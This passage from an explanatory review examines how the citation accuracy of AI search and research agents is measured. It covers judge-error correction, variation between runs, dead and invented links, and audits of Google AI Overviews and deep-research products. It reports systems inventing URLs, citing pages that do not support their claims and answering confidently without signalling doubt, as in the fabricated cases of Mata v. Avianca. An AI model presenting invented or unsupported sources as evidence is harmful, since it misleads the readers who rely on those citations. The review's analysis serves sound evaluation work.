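The same citations therefore had a precision of 89% or 40%, depending on the grader. Much of this gap probably comes from differing definitions, because people and GPT-4o accepted citations that supported only part of a statement, while ALCE often rejects them. GPT-4o was stricter than people on recall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to cited snippets with unclear references such as "he" or "our method". People and GPT-4o ranked the three models in the same order, but ALCE reversed the top two.

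Agreement can also look better or worse than it is when nearly all the claims are supported. In DEER, two people independently checked 100 claims with a kappa of 0.80, and their final labels included 82 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones. The version of GPT-5 mini that Han and colleagues chose was 77% accurate on this set. A judge that called every claim supported would have been right on 82 of the 87 claims with these labels, or 94%, but would have found no errors. The team therefore made a second set by changing numbers or reversing meanings in supported claims, and GPT-5 mini was 88.5% accurate on it. These deliberate changes may be easier to detect than the errors research systems actually make.

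The automatic test that Hirsch and colleagues used to trace errors between agents agreed with people on 76% of sentences. An agreement rate alone doesn't show how often a judge accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones, so it can't show whether the judge makes a report look better or worse than it is.

### Correcting the score for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge passes 70% of the claims in a set of reports. A comparison with human labels shows that it accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. Let θ be the true share of supported claims. The judge's passes come from both groups:

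0.70 = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

0.70 = 0.30 + 0.65θ

θ = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

The estimated true rate is about 62%. In 1,000 claims, about 615 would be supported, and the judge would pass 585 of those. It would also pass 115 of the 385 unsupported claims, for a total of 700. About one in six of the claims it passes would be unsupported. The correction adjusts only the total, so it doesn't show which claims are unsupported.

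*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the general form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives, p is the share of claims the judge passes, q₁ is the share of supported claims it accepts, and q₀ is the share of unsupported claims it rejects:

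θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Uncorrected scores can be too high or too low. With the judge in this example, a system with no supported claims would score 30%, and one whose claims were all supported would score 95%. The uncorrected score is too high when fewer than about 86% of claims are supported and too low when more are.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge accepted 20% of unsupported claims instead of 30%, the corrected figure would be 67%, and if it accepted 40%, the figure would be 55%. This rate is hard to estimate when few claims are unsupported. With five unsupported claims, as in DEER's original set, the difference between 20% and 40% is a single claim.

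The denominator, often written J, is the judge's acceptance rate for supported claims minus its acceptance rate for unsupported ones, here 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The correction multiplies any error in the share of passed claims by 1/J. If the two rates are nearly equal, J is near zero and the corrected score is almost meaningless.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems each have a true support rate of 62%. The judge accepts 30% of the first system's unsupported claims but 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more plausible ones. It therefore accepts 70% of all the first system's claims and 78% of the second's. If the evaluator measures the judge's errors only on the first system and applies the same correction to both, the corrected rates are 62% and 74%. The correction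 widens a false gap from 8 points to 12. To avoid this, evaluators need human labels for claims from every system they compare.

Using a different judge may change the ranking less than the scores. When Han and colleagues scored 90 reports with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the judges' rankings had an average correlation of about 0.90 on DEER's combined measure of support and source quality. However, all three judges could make the same mistakes.

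### Why does the score change when nothing was fixed?

A search system can cite different pages each time someone asks the same question, because the model's wording varies by chance and the search may return different results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) measured this variation in Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini. For each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear), Sielinski submitted the same 200 queries to each system once a day for nine days. He also repeated queries at ten-minute intervals, which left little time for web pages to change.

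In one sample of SearchGPT's answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of citations and Runner's World about 6.0%. The 95% confidence intervals, 5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%, overlap, so the sample doesn't clearly show which site SearchGPT cites more often. Sielinski calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the collected answers and recording how much the result varies. Rankings of frequently cited sites also changed between samples.

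The study measured which sites the systems cited and did not test whether the pages supported the answers. Citation accuracy could vary less than the choice of sites if a system replaced one good source with another, but an evaluator would have to run each question more than once to find out.

Cited pages can also change. If a system cites the city's page to support a period of 21 days and the city later changes the period to 28, the page will no longer support the claim when someone checks it next month. A page can also gain the missing information after the system cites it, so that it appears to have supported the claim all along. Sielinski compared checksums, short codes computed from a page's content that change when the content does, and found that most of the cited pages hadn't changed. The changes in citations therefore came mainly from the search systems.

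Evaluators can avoid most problems with changing pages by saving a copy of each cited page when the system answers. The program described in *sciwrite-lint* accepts saved web pages for this kind of check. Saved copies also let evaluators separate the causes of a changed score. Running the judge again on the same answers and saved pages shows how much its verdicts vary. Downloading the pages again shows how much changes to the pages affect the score, and asking the questions again shows how much the system's answers vary.

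Sample size limits the precision of a citation accuracy estimate. If 70 of 100 independent claims are supported, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Claims from the same report are rarely independent, because several may rely on one page and all fail if that page is wrong or missing. A hundred claims from five reports therefore give a less precise estimate than a hundred claims from a hundred reports, and a bootstrap should resample whole reports instead of individual claims.

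## How accurate are the citations of current systems?

The largest recent audit found that the cited pages failed to support about 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews. In a 2026 test of research agents built on leading models, the cited pages failed to support the claims 23% to 61% of the time. Failure rates in other audits range from 6% to above 90%. Some of this spread comes from real differences between systems, but much of it comes from the audits' different tasks and counting methods.

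### Finding the source of an excerpt

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search tools in February 2025. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly.

In an unusual task, the researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They checked by hand whether the tool had found the right article, publisher and link.

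The researchers supplied an excerpt and wanted the original article, whereas most people ask a question and want sources for the answer. A copy of the article on Yahoo News would support every word of the excerpt but would not count as the original. Some publishers had also disallowed the tools' crawlers. The 60% therefore shows how poorly the tools identified news articles, not how often the links in their ordinary answers were wrong.

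The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right and more wrong answers than the free ones, because they declined less often. The test ran each excerpt through each tool only once, so a second run could have given somewhat different results.

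### Do the links open?

In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 responses cited a URL that opened an error page, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited invented or broken URLs.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links on a larger scale. They tried to open the 23,269 links in stored answers by ten systems to 100 research tasks. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were dead. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified the address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, the systems had invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their links.

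The team calls these rates a lower bound, but they could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

Archived copies help explain why links fail. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made the addresses up. About two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once led to real pages, so the system probably relied on an outdated search index. Gemini Deep Research invented 13.3% of its links, the highest rate, compared with 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suspect that writing a report in many steps leads a model to blend addresses it has seen. However, OpenAI Deep Research also works in many steps, and it invented only 3.5% of its links.

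Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The team gave three newer models a tool for checking web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. The experiment measured only whether links opened, so a model could have replaced a dead link with a working one that didn't support the claim.

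### Do the pages support the claims?

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains the 100 tasks that Rao and colleagues later used, half in English and half in Chinese, covering 22 fields. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed every statement that had a link, removed duplicates and checked whether the linked page supported each one. The share of statements supported, a form of citation precision, was 90% for Perplexity Deep Research, 84% for Grok Deeper Search, 81% for Gemini Deep Research and 78% for OpenAI Deep Research. For twelve models with ordinary search, it ranged from 39% to 94%.

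A high score can come from a report with few citations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94%, but its answers averaged about ten supported citations and fewer than one unsupported one. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations and, if its 81% score applies to the total, about 25 unsupported ones. A reader who wants many sources might prefer Gemini's report, but would have more unsupported citations to weed out.

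*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found lower scores. It tested nine search and research products in August 2025 on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, often worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The share of citations that supported the statement they were attached to ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary search to 79% for GPT-5 with deep research.

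The team also measured what share of relevant statements had no support in any source the system listed, including sources it didn't cite for that statement. The share was 12.5% for GPT-5 with deep research and 97.5% for Perplexity's research mode.

The finding that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's answers had no support is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, which makes three or four accurate citations per answer. Yet at a rate of 97.5%, only about one answer in six would contain a relevant statement with support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. GPT-5's deep research mode also scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures. These oddities are a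 reason not to rely on any single figure from this audit.

#### Leading models in 2026

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents and tested each citation in three ways. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links worked, and 81% to 96% led to a page on the same topic as the claim. But only 39% to 77% of the citations led to a page that supported the facts in the claim, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest and GPT-5 mini lowest. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right subject may therefore trust a claim that the page doesn't support.

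Some of these failures may come from the software that matched claims to links. If several sentences had no link of their own, the software assigned them the link at the end of the passage. If the writer meant that link to cover only the last sentence, the earlier ones would fail. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. The shares of questions on which models produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

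Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the agents could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual test fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The team attributes the decline to information overload, because an agent that reads more pages has more facts to mix up.

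That is plausible, but the starting points are uncertain. The values at two calls, 78.6% and 80.0%, are what 11 out of 14 citations and 4 out of 5 would give, so they may be based on very few citations. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. From 10 to 100 calls, its score fell only from 46% to 37%. Longer reports may also contain more sentences without links of their own, which the matching software would handle badly. Claude's decline was steadier and is better evidence that more searching can make citations less accurate.

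### Google's AI Overviews

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews seem to disagree. The start-up Oumi ran the first for The New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi examined 4,326 searches in two rounds. The share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, to 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

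More of the answers were correct in February than in October, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages failed to fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Out of 100 searches, the number of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40, while the number that were correct without full support rose from about 31 to 51. Gemini 3 may have drawn more on its training data and depended less on the pages it linked to. Or it may have written longer answers, which would give the linked pages more details to support. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

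Some answers were wrong even though Google had found the right page. In one case, Google answered that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to a website that listed him as a member.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. OpenAI also built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed, so they are harder than ordinary searches. These are good reasons not to apply the 91% to everyday use, but they matter less for the comparison between October and February, because Oumi used the same benchmark in both rounds.

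Oumi used its own model, HallOumi, to decide whether pages supported the answers, and that model can make mistakes. If it was too strict, both the 37% and the 56% are too high, although the increase could still be real. Overviews can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart, but over thousands of searches these differences should mostly cancel out.

#### Where "one in nine" comes from

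Petrova (2026) reported in November that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support. The figure comes from Xu and Iqbal's audit, which also compared the credibility of the sites Google cited with that of its ordinary results. The researchers' university, WashU (2026), describes it as the broadest independent audit of AI Overviews so far.

The team searched for trending queries in March and April 2026 and divided the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. A model judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited. It classified 7.0% of the claims as absent from those pages, 2.7% as contradicting a cited page and 1.4% as having sources that disagreed. In total, 11.0% of the claims had one of these problems. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon.

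The 11% could be too high. The team didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every failed claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather and school-closure pages had also changed by the time the team saved them, so some accurate claims failed. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims passed.

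Other choices made the test easier to pass. The judge accepted claims even when the sources supported them only in broader terms, and the support could come from any page cited in the overview, even if Google had linked the claim to a different page. People agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 verdicts, but they checked the same matched sources, so they may have missed support that the judge had overlooked elsewhere.

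The 11% failure rate is probably so much lower than Oumi's 56% mainly because it counts individual claims rather than whole answers. An overview in this audit contained about 13 claims on average, and a single unsupported claim means that the whole answer is not fully supported. At least one claim was unsupported in 58.1% of the overviews, which is close to Oumi's figure. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two audits used different questions and checkers.

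### A benchmark from a vendor

*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, which sells one of the systems it ranks. The company took 1,000 difficult requests from users of its research product, had a model rewrite and expand them, and chose 100. Outside experts helped write an average of 39 grading criteria for each task. Perplexity's system scored highest, with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with search (59.8%), Gemini Deep Research (59.0%) and two versions of OpenAI Deep Research (52.1% and 41.9%).

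Only 12% of the criteria behind these scores concern citations, mainly whether the report cites primary sources, while about half concern facts that the report should contain. A system could therefore score well overall with poor links.

The source of the tasks could have affected the ranking in either direction. Perplexity selected requests whose users had reacted badly to an earlier answer, and it sent a task back for revision if its own system scored above 90%. Both steps made the test harder for Perplexity. But the tasks also reflect what its customers ask for, and companies develop their products for such requests. The ranking was the same with three different model judges, so the choice of judge doesn't explain Perplexity's lead. An independent group would have to repeat the test with tasks from another source to show whether the lead is general.

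### Why do the scores differ so much?

The figures in the last column measure different things. In some rows a high number is good, and in others it is bad.

| Audit | Date | Systems | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | Feb 2025 | 8 search tools | 1,600 queries | Wrong answers about an article's source | Over 60% |
| Du and colleagues | Published June 2025 | 4 deep research systems | 100 tasks | Citations that support the statement | 78–90% |
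| | | 12 models with search | 100 tasks | Citations that support the statement | 39–94% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Aug 2025 | 9 search and research products | 303 questions | Citations that support the statement | 31–79% |
| | | | | Relevant statements without support in any listed source | 12.5–97.5% |
| The Decoder (Oumi's test) | Oct 2025, Feb 2026 | Google AI Overviews | 4,326 searches | Correct answers without full support | 37%, then 56% |
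| *DRACO* | Published Feb 2026 | 7 systems | 100 tasks | Overall quality, with 12% of criteria on citations | 42–71% |
| Xu and Iqbal | Mar–Apr 2026 | Google AI Overviews | 98,020 claims | Claims without consistent support | 11% |
| Rao and colleagues | Published Apr 2026 | 10 systems | 23,269 links | Dead links | 5–18% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 11 leading models | Up to 130 questions | Citations that support the claim | 39–77% |

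Citation accuracy depends partly on the task. An overview of a football result may need only one news story, while a research report has to combine many sources, which leaves more room for error. Perplexity's research product scored 90% in the test by Du and colleagues and 58% in *DeepTRACE* a few months later, and Gemini's scored 81% and 50%. Both companies could have changed their products in the meantime, but the debate questions and the different judge are at least as likely to explain the lower scores.

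The choice of which statements to count can matter even more. Du and colleagues counted only statements with a link, so missing citations did not lower an agent's score, whereas *DREAM* (2026) penalises missing citations. Two open-source agents scored 4.78 and 1.03 out of 100 on *DREAM*'s measure of citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cited particular sources for their claims. One of them ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 54% in the test by Onweller and colleagues. The software around a model, including its instructions for citing, can therefore make a large difference to citation scores.

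Measured accuracy also depends on whether the judge tests each citation separately or all the cited pages together. Suppose an answer gives the driver the right appeal period but attaches the link to the wrong sentence. The claim passes Xu and Iqbal's test because one of the pages cited in the overview supports it, but it fails the test used by Onweller and colleagues, which checks each claim against its own link.

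The judges also differ in quality. In *DeepTRACE*, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with people's verdicts, which the team describes as moderate agreement. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand while adjusting their judge, but that review doesn't show how often the final version was wrong.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. Comparisons within one audit are safer, because every system answered the same questions and was scored by the same judge.

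### Law, medicine and human writers

How accurate citations on medical topics appear to be depends on which kind of error an audit counts. In Google's AI Overviews, 94.8% of claims in the health category were supported, the highest share of any category, although only 74 of the overviews were about health. Xu and Iqbal think Google may apply stricter rules to subjects where errors can cause harm.

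Rao and colleagues asked three models questions from experts in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 9.4% of its links across all fields. In the same field, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's links and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were dead. A doctor who follows a dead link can't use it to check the claim, but the claim may still be true.

There is less evidence on law. Google's overviews on law and government are somewhere between 86% and 91% supported, judging by the rates Xu and Iqbal give for other categories. That category includes news about government as well as legal questions, so the figure is weak evidence about legal research. *DRACO* includes law and medicine, but its tasks in those fields have the fewest citation criteria, about three each, compared with nearly six for academic tasks. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New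 York attorney for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

None of these audits graded human writers in the same way. People also cite sources that don't support their claims, so an 11% failure rate could be better or worse than a typical journalist's or scientist's. The Tow Center's test allows a rough comparison, but only with ordinary Google search, which could find every article that the chatbots had to identify. To get a human baseline, an auditor could give the same questions to people and to research systems, remove the names from the answers and have the same judges check every citation.

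### Are citations getting more accurate?

Links probably work more often than they did in early 2025. In the Tow Center's test, more than half of Gemini's responses had a broken or invented link, while in the test by Onweller and colleagues, about 94% of the links from Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked. The tasks were different, however, because a model that has to supply the address of one particular article may guess it, while a research agent can cite any page it has opened.

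The evidence on support doesn't show a similar improvement. In Oumi's test, the only one here that repeated the same kind of measurement on the same product, support got worse while accuracy improved. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the result may apply only to Google's change of model.

Newer models also did not consistently score higher in the test by Onweller and colleagues. Scores fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6. If each model answered only about 30 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

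The audits do not establish that citations first improved and then got worse, even though their results follow that pattern by date. Measuring a trend would require testing each new version of a product with the same questions and the same judge, and saving copies of the pages. Until someone does this, the results support only the conclusion that, in early 2026, a link from a leading system usually opened a relevant page, but readers still had to check whether that page supported the claim.
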